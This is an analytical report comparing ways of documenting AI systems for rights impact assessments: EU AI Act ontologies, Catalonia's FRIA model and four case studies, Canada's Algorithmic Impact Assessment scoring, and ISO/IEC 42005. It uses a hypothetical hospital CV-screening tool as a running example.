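The website does not cover banned practices and tells users to rule them out first. A later paper, *Semantic Patterns of Prohibited AI Systems in the EU AI Act* (Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis, 2025), tries to write rules for those practices as well. The rules did not need to identify the deployer, but some needed details of the harm, including its severity and who suffers it.

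For three of the bans, including the one on manipulative techniques, these facts come only from a risk assessment. For example, a chatbot might impersonate someone's friend and trick them into sending money, yet have "conversation" as its stated purpose. An assessor must record that the chatbot deceives people, impairs their decisions and causes serious loss before the software can recognise that the ban applies.

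The code contains an unstated legal judgement about how serious the loss must be. The Act bans manipulation that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm", but the published rule checks for the label "extremely high severity". An assessor who enters "high" for the loss of someone's savings would get no warning. The researchers acknowledge that lawyers and policymakers still need to validate their interpretation. They also found the SHACL version hard to read because its conditions about harm are nested, so they wrote a simpler if-then version in a language called N3. That version would make it easier for a lawyer to spot the problem with severity.

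### Article 27, phrase by phrase

Rintamäki and Pandit wanted to represent the whole FRIA as data, rather than classify systems. The data covers who carried out the assessment and when, whether the law requires it, the facts it is based on, its outcome, and whether the deployer has notified the authority. To represent the facts, they matched each phrase of Article 27(1) with a concept, mostly from the DPV. The hospital's entries are illustrative.

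| Phrase in Article 27(1) | Concept | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Deployer's processes | AI process | Shortlisting, from application to rejection letter |
| (a) Intended purpose | Intended purpose | Ranking job applicants, according to the provider |
| (b) Period of time | Duration | Fixed, three years |
| (b) Frequency | Frequency | Four rounds a year |
| (b) Intended to be used | Intended use | Scoring CVs for ward posts |
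| (c) Categories of persons and groups | Data subject, AI subject or a new concept | Applicants, including nurses who trained abroad |
| (c) Likely to be affected | Likelihood, consequence and impact | Foreign-trained nurses probably get lower scores |
| (d) Specific risks of harm | Risk and harm | Unrecognised diplomas |
| (e) Human oversight | Human involvement for oversight | A second recruiter reads 30 low-scoring CVs |
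| (e) Instructions for use | Instructions for use | The provider's manual |
| (f) Measures if risks materialise | Risk mitigation, governance and incident procedures | A fresh review; suspension of the tool |

Most of the rows are straightforward, but some lose part of the law's meaning. The ontology represents complaints using concepts for managing and reporting incidents. A nurse who disputes a low score is not reporting an incident, so a hospital that followed the labels might describe its procedure for software failures and forget the one for applicants' complaints. The ontology represents "likely" with a probability field, but it does not specify how probable an effect must be before a group belongs on the list.

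The categories of people caused the most trouble. The DPV already had a useful list of data subjects, such as adults, minors and tourists, but it defined them as people whose data an organisation processes. The FRIA concerns people subject to the AI system, a category closer to AIRO's "AI subject". Copying the list under a second heading would create duplicates, and changing the original could break descriptions that organisations already use.

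Rintamäki and Pandit suggest either widening the DPV's "data subject" to include AI subjects or creating a broader concept, "human subject", with data subjects and AI subjects as two kinds of it. The broader concept seems better for a hospital that has to write both assessments. If "data subject" also covered people whose data nobody processes, a query for the DPIA would return people with no data to access or delete.

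Neither solution clearly covers everyone whom Article 27 protects. The nurse whose screen reader cannot handle the online form is affected, but whether she is an AI subject depends on the definition. AIRO's definition includes her because it covers anyone affected by the use of AI. Rintamäki and Pandit describe AI subjects more narrowly, as people subjected to its use. A separate concept for affected persons would remove this ambiguity.

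The proposal for recording outcomes is more promising. The DPV already lists the rights in the EU Charter, and Rintamäki and Pandit want to add a concept for an impact on each right and on each ground of discrimination, such as sex or race. A small market surveillance authority could then pick out every FRIA that reports a risk of racial discrimination and read those first. Deployers would have to submit data instead of scanned documents, and the Commission's planned online tool could make that possible.

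### Drafts by language models

Someone still has to turn ordinary text into statements that software can read, which is slow to do by hand. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis could annotate the Act's bans by hand because there are so few. For large numbers of AI uses, their 2025 paper suggests combining language models with ontologies and taking precautions against invented facts.

Several projects have tried parts of this. According to Golpayegani, ExploreGen uses a language model to identify the five concepts in a use and uses them to help determine its risk level. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) includes the five concepts in the prompt so that the model's descriptions of mobile and wearable uses share the same structure. A-ERAP, an older kind of language tool from the research project that funded the thesis, recognises terms in a text and links them to entries in VAIR.

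Bogucka and colleagues developed an impact assessment report template at Nokia Bell Labs that also organises its description of the use around the five concepts, and suggests VAIR as a guide for filling them in. Golpayegani finds the template more detailed on risks than the AI Card, but it has no machine-readable form. It would still be a convenient starting point for a language model, because the model would have to name a deployer and an AI subject instead of writing generally about efficiency.

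The language model in the *Atlas of AI Risks* mistakenly rated vaguely described uses as low risk. If software passed such a rating straight to a rule check, a gap in the description would produce a favourable result. A form could reduce this danger by accepting "unknown" as an answer and blocking classification until a person has replaced that answer.

The uses in that study were also imaginary, so the model could not get facts about a real deployment wrong, as it could for the hospital. A model trained on many brochures for recruitment software might write that a recruiter reviews every score, because brochures usually include this claim, when in fact nobody opens the lower pages. The statement would still be valid RDF and satisfy a SHACL rule that requires human oversight.

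Asking an employee to approve the draft helps only if the employee is willing to disagree with it. Police officers using VioGén were allowed to raise its risk score, but Golpayegani cites a report that in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs. A compliance officer with an hour to review 30 drafted fields may do the same. It would be safer to let the model draft the fields that someone can check against a document, such as the provider's stated purpose, and have the recruiters describe their own work. The FRIA ontology can record which person or tool created the document, so a later reader could at least see where the text came from.

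A useful trial would have a model draft descriptions from the documents of real deployments, compare them with descriptions by people who work there, and count the affected groups that each leaves out. The share of correct risk levels is easier to measure, but it reveals little about omissions.

### Benefits and costs for a deployer

The clearest benefit is easier updating. The hospital's facts appear in its DPIA, its FRIA and its entry in the EU database, so anyone who corrects one copy has to remember to correct the others. With a single set of statements, the hospital would make the correction once. The software cannot decide when an update is necessary, though. Golpayegani and colleagues point out in the AI Cards paper that it is unclear which modifications are substantial enough to require new documentation. A query can show that the provider retrained the model in June, but the hospital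 has to judge whether this matters for foreign-trained nurses.

Comparing the provider's and deployer's descriptions would be most valuable before a purchase. Golpayegani designed a format, AIUP, in which a provider can state which uses it permits and on what conditions. In the example, the provider permits the use of Proctify to detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests, provided that the deployer trains its staff not to rely too heavily on the alarms. If the provider of the CV tool stated in this format that the tool was for assessing external applicants, and the hospital described its plan to select its own nurses for promotion, software could flag the mismatch before anyone signed a contract.

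A common vocabulary would also help organisations exchange information. The Act requires the EU database to be machine-readable, and Golpayegani proposed a catalogue format, AICat, that could support it. AICat covers short facts such as the provider's name and the countries where a system is available, but it leaves out longer texts such as the summary of the FRIA, from which the public would learn much more.

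All these benefits depend on both sides using the same terms, and on somebody keeping the terms current. Golpayegani had to review AIRO when ISO published new standards in 2022 and 2023, and again with each new version of the Act. A deployer has similar work on a smaller scale. Even experts make mistakes. In the example of the deceptive chatbot, one line gives its purpose as `engage_in_human_like_conversation`, and a later line defines `engage_human_like_conversation`. A person would hardly notice the missing "in", but software treats the two names as unrelated. The mistake does no harm there because the relevant rule doesn't use the purpose, but in a hospital's file it could hide a system from a search.

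There is little evidence yet that the benefits outweigh this work. In the survey on AI Cards, most of the 50 participants thought the machine-readable version would be at least somewhat useful for building automated tools, structuring the EU database and establishing a common language. The last of these was the most popular, but none of the participants had to maintain a description for a year. AIRO and VAIR got full marks in an automated test of how easy they are to find, access and reuse. The test checks only the files, so a vocabulary could pass even if no deployer understood it.

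Golpayegani acknowledges that the thesis tested its tools on a handful of examples, and that real cases of compliance with the Act did not yet exist and might not for several years. Apart from citations and inclusion in the DPV, the thesis records uptake mainly in student projects and a related vocabulary of health risks.

A council with two AI systems can update its documents by hand in an afternoon and has no reason to learn SHACL. A hospital group with 40 systems and yearly staff changes has more to gain, especially if its software supplier lets staff fill in an ordinary form instead of writing code. Either could start with a spreadsheet that has one row per system and column headings from the DPV. The spreadsheet would provide the common language that the survey participants valued most, and a programmer could convert it to RDF later.

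## Catalonia's assessment model, template and tool

AI Cards and the FRIA ontology have had little testing on real projects. In January 2025, the Catalan Data Protection Authority (APDCAT), which supervises how public bodies in Catalonia handle personal data, presented a FRIA method and four assessments of real projects. APDCAT called the method the first in Europe to be applied to specific cases.

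Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, led the work and based the method on *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. The working group included data protection officers and other staff from universities, public bodies, a health foundation and a bank. In *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (2025), Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues set out the method and the four cases, which concern cancer treatment, university dropouts, staff selection and care for older people.

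### From answers to ratings

The assessor starts with 20 questions in four sections. Section A covers the system's aims, main features, countries of use and types of data, as well as the people it may affect and the organisations responsible for it. In section B, the assessor names the fundamental rights at stake and the laws, courts and decisions that protect them. Section C covers existing policies and impact assessments. Section D covers the groups and organisations that should take part, as well as suppliers, publicity and staff training.

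The group kept the list short on purpose. Mantelero and colleagues think no questionnaire can cover every use of AI, and they expect assessors to add their own questions. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights also warn against reducing a FRIA to a checklist. But the list has gaps that a deployer could easily miss. It has no question about how long or how often the organisation will use the system, although Article 27 requires the assessment to cover both. It also has none about equipment, although Mantelero warns about poor diagnostic instruments.

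For each right at risk, the assessor then makes four estimates, each on a scale of low, medium, high and very high. The scale has four levels partly because assessors tend to pick the middle level when there is one.

| Estimate | Meaning | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance that the harm occurs | Unlikely or very unlikely | Very likely |
| Exposure | The share of the identified people who could suffer it | Few or very few | Almost all |
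| Gravity | How badly it affects their rights | Minor | Serious or even irreversible |
| Effort | How hard it is to undo | Some time or irritation | Impossible, as with lasting illness or death |

Probability and exposure together give the *likelihood* of harm, and gravity and effort give its *severity*. The assessor combines likelihood and severity into an overall impact on that right. The assessor does not calculate a total for the whole system, because Mantelero and colleagues argue that one right cannot make up for another. For example, a small effect on data protection does not offset a large effect on free expression. If a competing interest might justify the harm, the assessor weighs that interest against the harm afterwards.

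The description affects the ratings most directly through exposure, which is measured as a share of the people the assessor has identified. Suppose a university has 20,000 students, 200 of whom receive adapted teaching, and its software misjudges all 200. If the description treats all students as one group, 1% are affected and exposure is low. If it lists the 200 as a separate group, exposure is very high.

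### The four projects

Mantelero and colleagues let each organisation fill in the template in its own way, so some descriptions are much fuller than others.

| Project | Purpose | People | Data | Setting | Main risk found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer imaging | Predicting a patient's response to treatment, side effects and next five years | Patients aged 18 to 85 | Scans, sex, age, country, details of the cancer and its treatment | Trained in Europe, for use worldwide | Poorer treatment for ethnic groups missing from the training data |
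| Learning platform | Predicting which students will drop out | Students | School records, enrolment forms, results, personal circumstances | Universities in Spain, possibly partners abroad | Misleading predictions and stigma |
| Staff selection | Estimating how well each employee suits a vacancy | Employees and candidates | Grade, duties, productivity, compliance, type of workplace | A company's human resources department in Spain | Repeating past discrimination |
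| ATENEA voice assistant | Calls, appointments and reminders | People over 65 who live alone | Contacts, appointments, reminders, device settings | A tablet at home, in pilot areas | Failing people with speech or language difficulties |

The main risk in the cancer project follows from two facts in the description. The developers train the system on data from 5,000 patients in ten European countries, and they intend to distribute it worldwide after tests that include centres in Asia, Africa and South America. Medical images can differ between ethnic groups, so the system may be less accurate for patients unlike those in the training data. The team rated the impact on non-discrimination very high.

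The team rated the impact on the right to health separately for four combinations of circumstances, because the harm depends on where the patient lives and whether later check-ups could correct a mistake. It rated the impact high for European patients whose check-ups could correct a mistake, and very high for the other three combinations. An assessor who knew only that the system was for "cancer patients" would have had no reason to separate these cases.

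The team proposes adding under-represented groups to the training data and expects the impact on non-discrimination to fall to medium. This forecast would be hard to check with the data on the project's list, which includes each patient's country but not ethnicity.

The learning platform is meant to help tutors support students before they give up. It combines the university's existing data with records from students' earlier schools and facts such as whether they have a job or a scholarship. In the original design, colours from green to red showed each student's risk of dropping out. While discussing the case, the group decided that only tutors should see individual predictions. Teachers see only figures for the whole class, so that they don't unconsciously stigmatise weaker students, and the students' own view was removed to spare them stress. The project also dropped the idea of using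 health data on special needs and disabilities.

These improvements came from describing who would see what. But hiding the prediction from students means they cannot point out when it is wrong. The written description also doesn't match the new design, since section A still lists students among those who will see the dashboards.

When asked who might be affected, including vulnerable people, the university team answered only "Students". Smaller groups appear later in the risk table, because the model lacks information that could explain the results of students who need adapted teaching or who do not identify with a particular gender. The team considered harm to these students' dignity highly probable, but rated exposure low because there are few of them, which made the likelihood medium. The cancer team measured exposure *within* the ethnic groups concerned and rated it very high. If the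 university team had done the same, the likelihood would have been very high too.

The assessment also found that the platform doesn't account for events such as the death of a close relative. The team wants staff to look at each student's situation individually and to consider adding such events to the model. Adding them might make the predictions fairer, but the university would hold even more private information about its students.

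The staff selection tool received a low rating for every right. It ranks employees by their estimated suitability for a vacancy, including people who have not applied for it, and human resources staff decide whether to use the ranking. The company considered discrimination improbable because it had checked the tool for bias, but it published no test results. It also named no vulnerable groups among its employees. Productivity is one of the inputs, so someone who has just returned from parental leave or a long illness might rank lower. An assessor who read only the words "employees and candidates" would not think of this.

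The company's rating of the effort needed to undo a wrong result is more thoughtful. It rated this effort high because the mistake might be discovered only after somebody else has the job. But it assessed the tool with most safeguards already in place and did not rate the risk again after its one further measure, training staff not to rely too heavily on the ranking. According to Mantelero and colleagues, showing that safeguards work requires comparing the risk before and after they are applied.

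### The tablet that listens

ATENEA runs on a tablet without buttons. An older person can ask it to call a relative or the emergency number, book a doctor's appointment, or remind them to take medicine. A public-private partnership is testing it with several municipalities.

The list of data in section A includes phone numbers, family relationships and appointments, but not recordings of the user's voice. Those appear only in the risk table, where the team explains that the tablet listens to all conversation while it waits for the words "Hello ATENEA". The sound stays on the device until someone says those words. After that, the conversation goes to the cloud, where the system processes it and stores it to train the algorithm. The search for risks thus brought out a detail missing from section A, which is a good reason to return to that section before finishing. The team could then also have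 added visitors, such as neighbours, since the microphone can pick them up too and the description lists only users.

The team also noticed that ATENEA may not understand people with a speech impairment or a poor command of Catalan and Spanish. It rated the impact on non-discrimination high, and proposed training the assistant to cope better and restricting who can use it. It then reduced the exposure rating to low, partly because of limits on use related to language skills, and the overall impact fell to medium.

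This is a serious flaw in how the team applied the method. An organisation could improve its discrimination rating by turning away the people most likely to suffer discrimination, because people who get no service would not count as badly served. The team considered non-users under another right, access to services of general economic interest, where it counted people whom ATENEA had not reached for lack of public money or information. It could have counted people with speech difficulties there too.

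### Evidence from four selected projects

The cases show that organisations can use the method on real projects and that it can change a design. They also indicate roughly how much work it takes. Mantelero and colleagues report that people with suitable experience can finish a first round in two or three three-hour meetings. DigiMed's *FRIA model* (2025), a summary from Mantelero's university, concludes that a well-designed FRIA does not overburden organisations.

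That conclusion may not hold for a village council. In each case, the organisation's own experts, usually its data protection officer, made a first analysis and discussed it with a FRIA specialist. Experts from all the participating organisations then reviewed it, and the first team revised it. Few deployers will have this much help. The company with the staff selection tool also had an established system of controls, including 144 from a guide by Spain's data protection agency.

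The teams struggled even with help. The cancer team pointed out that a data protection officer knows privacy law but not necessarily health or discrimination law, and that comparing rights across continents would take more time and money than most organisations have. The university team found it especially hard to estimate the risk that would remain after its safeguards.

Some of the ratings are also inconsistent. At least in the Croatian edition of the guide, high likelihood and medium severity produce a medium impact for the learning platform but a high impact for ATENEA. Medium likelihood and low severity produce a low impact in the staff selection case but a medium impact in the cancer case. These may be slips that remained after several experts reviewed the cases. A deployer should therefore pay more attention to the reasons written beside a rating than to the rating itself.

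The selection also limits what readers can conclude from the cases. They are the first ones the group discussed, and they came from organisations that had volunteered for the project. Mantelero and colleagues left out some other cases for confidentiality, including ones in which the assessment had influenced the design. They present the four as honest working examples, not best practice, which makes them more useful because readers can see the weak answers too. APDCAT has since spoken of five tested cases and asked for more.

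None of the four cases includes a later check on whether the predicted harms occurred. Nor does any of them compare the method with another, so they can't show that it finds more risks than, say, a discussion based on Pandit and Rintamäki's list. It would take fairly little effort to have two teams describe and rate the same project separately, then compare which groups each had left out.

Other authorities have adopted the model without such a test. According to APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025), they are the Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities. Their interest is understandable, since worked examples were scarce, but it is little evidence of how well the model protects people.

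### The combined template

An organisation that needs both a DPIA and a FRIA can use DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. APDCAT launched DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers, and Mantelero's group worked within it. At a 2025 congress, APDCAT described its work on a combined model (Rijo, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, 2026), so the template probably dates from 2025 or later.

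The form opens with a page of general questions. The organisation states whether the project uses AI or a prohibited practice, and ticks the system's current stage, from research to deployment. It must also say whether a less intrusive method, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results, although ticking "no" does not explain why.

Part 1 then describes the project once for both assessments. It begins with the purpose, the context and a detailed account of the processing, which has to cover non-personal data as well. For the hospital with the CV tool, this would include the list of recognised diplomas. Four subsections follow:

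- *Personal data* covers each type of data, its source and how long the organisation keeps it. The organisation also notes any new purpose and any data that needs special protection. The examples go beyond the GDPR's special categories and include financial data and data on subsidies or gender-based violence.
- *Processing operations* is the place for what happens to the data. The hospital would follow a CV from upload to deletion here.
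- *The AI system* has about five pages, more than the other three subsections together. The form separates it from the operations because AI may affect only one or a few of them, as when the hospital collects CVs with an ordinary web form and uses AI only to score them.
- *Actors* are those involved in the processing. For the hospital, they would include the software provider and the cloud company as well as its own recruiters.

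In the rest of the form, the DPIA takes up 40 pages and the FRIA five, partly because the GDPR regulates data protection in much more detail than the AI Act regulates the FRIA. A compliance officer who works through the form in order reaches the questions on other fundamental rights on page 60, and may have little patience left for them.

### The desktop program

On 7 October 2026, APDCAT released a free program that guides organisations through the FRIA alone. It runs on Windows, macOS and Linux, in Catalan, Spanish or English, and produces a report in PDF or Word. According to Rijo, it makes no remote connections, so a hospital can enter confidential details about a supplier's product without sending them to anyone.

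Before any scoring, the user enters:

1. the system's name, which the program requires before it will save the project
2. its version, its owner, the AI models it uses and a short description
3. answers to the six questions of section A, starting with the system's objectives
4. the fundamental rights that the system may affect

The user then makes the four estimates for each right and enters safeguards, and the program recalculates the remaining risk. The fields for the version and the models are a useful addition to the original questionnaire. If the provider later replaces a model, the hospital can at least tell that its assessment covered the old one.

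Software that combines the estimates should also give the same result whenever the same pair of estimates is entered, which the published cases do not. It cannot correct a poor description, and APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. If the user treats 200 students as 1% of the university, the program will base its result on a low exposure.

The program's report cannot replace the European Commission's compulsory template, so deployers in the EU will have to copy their answers into that template once it is final.

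### Affected people and the description

None of the four published cases mentions affected people helping to write or check the assessment. ATENEA comes closest, because older people and their carers helped to design the assistant, and users confirmed their consent after hearing about the risks a second time. But helping to choose a tablet's functions does not involve checking whether the list of affected groups is complete.

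The other teams mostly named people who could have helped. The cancer team suggested patients' associations, and the university suggested families and teachers. The company with the staff selection tool named its own data protection, data and security teams and its legal department. It did inform employees and their representatives about the tool, including its logic and consequences. The question in section D is who *should* take part, so an organisation can answer it fully without contacting anybody.

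Mantelero and colleagues say that participation can help in judging likelihood and severity, while they treat expert knowledge as essential. This ranking is convenient for organisations, but experts are least likely to know the everyday details that belong in the description. The combined template has a heading for data subjects' opinions on page 33, long after the organisation has described the project, so data subjects can comment on the description but have no part in writing it.

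People also have to know that a system exists. CECU (2025) gives the example of RisCanvi, an algorithm that predicts reoffending in Catalan prisons. According to the federation, RisCanvi overestimated the risk, and the people it assessed did not know about the algorithm. They could hardly have told anyone that their records were wrong or out of date. Participation may also be difficult for public bodies. *Fundamental rights impact assessment for the use of artificial intelligence*, a comparison of several methods, lists it among the challenges of implementation, alongside technical capacity and supervision.

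Mantelero's May 2026 advice note for EU-funded researchers discusses participation earlier, before the guidelines for scoping a project. The note is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations, but it suits projects like the cancer tool, whose developers have to describe a system while they are still building it. It includes one questionnaire for researchers and another for the people who review their projects, so someone else also reads the description, which Article 27 does not require.

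For scoping, Mantelero separates people's legal rights from the ethical values of the groups among whom a system will operate. One example is a companion robot that may suggest values to schoolchildren as they talk. This could affect their education, their freedom of thought and religion, and cultural diversity. A lawyer can look up the rights, but the team has to ask families at a particular school what they would object to.

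Such a conversation can be short. The university could have shown its list of data to a few students who have jobs, children or adapted teaching, and asked how that data would misrepresent them. Their answers would probably have given section A a more useful entry than "Students".

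## Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the ISO/IEC 42005 standard

Canada's federal government and ISO have both set out what an organisation should record about an AI system. Canadian federal departments answer a fixed questionnaire, and software converts their answers into a score that determines which safeguards they must have. ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, instead lists subjects for organisations to describe in their own words and lets them set their own rating scales.

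To compare the two, suppose a Canadian federal department wants to use the same CV tool as the hospital to shortlist nurses, so that a recruiter interviews 40 of 400 applicants.

### Who answers the Canadian questionnaire

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA). It has been compulsory since the federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies the directive to systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning those that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Shortlisting nurses is probably such a decision. Software that follows fixed rules instead of learning from data is also covered, since the form has a box for it.

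Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the department must complete the AIA and publish the final results before the system goes into production. It must also update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The responsible official is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, or someone else the head of the department names, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024). The form asks for that official's name.

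The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, recommends that people from several disciplines fill in the form together. The department also has to consult its lawyers, ideally before it buys a product, because the supplier's trade secrets may limit the department's right to test it.

A department completes the AIA twice, at the start of the design phase and again before launch. Several questions change tense the second time. For example, the department first says whether it *will* test the tool on people with different disabilities, and later whether it *has*. It should publish the second version as final, so the public sees what the department says it did as well as what it planned.

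### The questions

As of May 2026, the AIA has 65 questions about risk in six areas. The examples below paraphrase the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), and the answers are illustrative.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Example | The department's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Has the department considered a process without automation? | Yes, but two more recruiters would cost too much |
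| System | 9 | 17 | Who developed the system, and who configured it? | A software company did both |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Is the algorithm a trade secret? | Yes |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | What is the decision about? | Employment |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the department reverse the effects? | Difficult to reverse, because somebody else has the job |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Who collected the training data? | A non-government third party |

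The form covers several things that Article 27 of the AI Act leaves out. The department must explain what would happen if it did not deploy the system and, if it has considered other options, why it prefers automation. It must also describe how the tool processes an application and what someone needs to know to interpret the score.

The questions about people are unusually good at identifying exclusion. The department states whether there are groups it should not use the system on, whether the system creates barriers for people with disabilities, and how badly it would affect someone it wrongly overlooked. A DPIA could miss the nurse whose screen reader cannot handle the online form, but at least two of these questions cover that case.

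The form leaves gaps on scale and setting. It has a question about the share of clients (the people the decisions are about) to whom the system applies, but none about their number, so an answer of "100%" could mean 400 nurses or four million taxpayers. It also has no direct question about where or how often the department uses the system.

### From points to duties

The six areas add up to at most 169 points, and a system's total is its *raw impact score*, R. Another 41 questions about consultations and safeguards give the *mitigation score*, M, of up to 77 points. The final score is then:

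- R, if M is below 80% of its maximum
- 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of its maximum or more

The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level. The point ranges here are approximate.

| Level | Impact | Percentage | Points out of 169 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little to none | 0–25% | Up to 42 |
| 2 | Moderate | 26–50% | 43 to 84 |
| 3 | High | 51–75% | 85 to 126 |
| 4 | Very high | 76–100% | 127 or more |

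Some duties are the same at every level, such as giving people a way to challenge a decision, while others depend on the level, such as how far humans have to be involved in decisions. Systems at Levels 2, 3 and 4 need a peer review, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The main advantage of a score is that departments can't decide for themselves whether a review is needed, since a department in a hurry would otherwise find reasons to consider its own system harmless.

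Safeguards make no difference to the impact level unless the mitigation score reaches the threshold. Suppose the CV tool has a raw impact score of 95, or 56%, which puts it at Level 3. With a mitigation score of 61, it stays at Level 3. With 62, its score drops to 80.75, or 48%, which puts it at Level 2. A department with 61 points has a strong reason to add one more safeguard, which is good if the safeguard works. But most of the mitigation questions are about whether a process exists, and a department can answer yes even if nobody follows the process.

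Adding up the scores for each area can also hide a serious harm. A system with the worst possible answers on the decision and its impact, and no points anywhere else, would score 60, or 36%, which is Level 2, "moderate impact". A system with the maximum score for project, system, algorithm and data, but no points for the decision or its impact, would score 109 and reach Level 3. Real systems are unlikely to come near either extreme, but the example shows why Mantelero and colleagues refused to calculate a total in the Catalan model.

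The impact scores also depend on the department's own judgment. The department rates the effect on people's rights as little, moderate, high or very high, then explains its rating in writing. The software scores only the rating, so "moderate" gets the same score even if the explanation describes qualified nurses losing interviews because of their foreign diplomas.

The most troubling rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instruction that departments that do not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for safeguards, since the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but it also lowers the risk score when information about a risk is missing. Suppose the tool would score 48 points, or 28%, if the department knew everything, but the provider will not say how it collected its training data. If the rule takes eight points off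 the risk score, the tool falls to 40 points, or 24%, which puts it at Level 1. It then needs no peer review, although an outside reviewer might have been able to get the missing answer.

The questions about whether the training data represents a department's clients or contains bias are better, because the department can answer "unsure" and must then explain why. The Secretariat could extend this option to every question about facts the provider holds, which would be a small change. It could also give "unsure" as many points as the worst answer, so that a department gains nothing by not asking the provider.

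### A published assessment

Departments publish their results on the Government of Canada's Open Government Portal, where anyone can download them. One entry, first released in November 2024 and modified in February 2026, covers a border agency's program for reporting remotely by smartphone and lists facial recognition among its keywords. It is available as a document and as a machine-readable JSON file. The EU's public database, by contrast, will contain only a summary of a public authority's FRIA findings.

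A 20-page example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning project in Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit scheme, shows how much the written answers matter. Its project description explains that:

- the new process gives priority to active claims
- officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about the file
- a separate branch reviews "undeclared contentious issues" for accuracy and fairness

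These answers show that the purpose is to manage a workload, that the people affected are benefit claimants, and that officers still handle some files themselves.

The fixed-choice answer about the system's capabilities is much less helpful. The department ticked "content generation", which today suggests a chatbot that writes letters. The choice is defensible because the form's definition of the term also includes categorising and triaging, but someone searching the portal for systems that sort benefit claims could easily miss this one.

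The project has a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Its safeguards did not lower the score, so its final score is also 30. That puts it at Level 1, which required no peer review or notice to clients in the version of the form used here. The level may be right, but one of the safeguards is that officers act when a client asks about the file, and clients who don't know that software has sorted their claims have little reason to ask. A reader can see this problem only by comparing the written description with the list of duties, because the score does not connect them.

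Other fixed choices on the current form would hide similar facts about the CV tool:

| Question | Answer | What the answer hides |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system connect to other IT systems? | Yes | Whether it can read former employees' sick leave |
| Who collected the input data? | A foreign government or non-government third party | Whether the source is a job site or a foreign police force |
| Is the algorithm hard to explain? | Yes | Whether a recruiter could at least tell an applicant which qualification was missing |
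| Does the tool need unstructured data such as text? | Yes | Whether it reads the whole CV or only the list of qualifications |

The assessment has a separate field for describing the input data, its source and how the department collected it, which could fill some of these gaps. A conscientious department would mention the job site there. The question about connected systems has no such field, so a department can answer yes without explaining.

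### How good are the published answers?

Little published research examines whether departments fill in the form well. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) looked at one completed assessment, for a tool that reads and evaluates employee reviews. It criticises a series of yes-or-no questions, including whether the stakes of the decision were very high, for leaving no room to elaborate. The questionnaire also recorded only the general type of training data. The paper concludes that such assessments describe a system's effects but neglect the technical reasons for them, while model cards do the opposite.

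This criticism is based on a single assessment, and the Secretariat has since addressed part of it. The 2025 wording no longer includes the question about stakes. Departments must now describe which model they use, why they chose it and how they checked the training data. They still answer only yes or no to the question about whether the algorithm is hard to explain.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), a classroom study, covers the Canadian form alongside one from the US government and one from Microsoft. A classroom study can help reveal which questions are confusing, but it is unlikely to show what officials leave out when their own project depends on the result.

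The government reviews the directive regularly, but these reviews are mostly about the rules. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* reviewed the policy and proposed amendments, and its disclaimer attributes the views in it to the policy team alone. The fourth review began with literature reviews and scans of the law and of other jurisdictions, according to the Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. Comparing completed forms with the systems they describe would require different work, such as visiting the recruiters to check whether they read the low-scoring CVs.

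The best evidence about Canadian disclosure comes from a study of the federal AI Register, which is separate from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and was released by the government in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems on the register, from 42 departments and agencies. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use to improve efficiency, and that the entries presented AI as reliable tools rather than as a source of decisions people might contest. The register obscured how much discretion staff had, what training they needed and how they dealt with uncertain results.

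These findings do not transfer directly to the AIA. The register is an inventory with short entries, while the AIA includes questions about discretion, staff training and recourse. Das and colleagues also studied only the register's entries, and did not audit the systems or watch anyone use them. But their warning about internal systems applies to both. The CV tool is internal in that only recruiters operate it, yet it determines which of 400 people outside the department get an interview.

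### What ISO/IEC 42005 covers

ISO/IEC 42005 is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. It is guidance, so an organisation can follow part of it or none. The full text has 39 pages and costs 181 Swiss francs. The official preview is free and includes the contents list, but it leaves out the explanation under most of the headings. A job applicant who hears that an employer "follows ISO/IEC 42005" would have to pay to find out what that should involve. Canada's questionnaire is free to use and adapt under an open licence.

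Clause 6 of the standard sets out what to document. The table applies the clause's main descriptive headings, as listed in ISO's preview, to the CV tool. The entries are illustrative, and the last column gives the closest match in Canada's form.

| Heading in ISO/IEC 42005 | Possible entry for the CV tool | Closest Canadian question |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choosing 40 of 400 applicants to interview | Why is the department automating, and which needs will this meet? |
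| Intended uses | Ranking outside applicants for nursing posts | How will the department keep the system to those needs? |
| Unintended uses | Choosing which staff to promote | Are there groups to whom it should not apply the system? |
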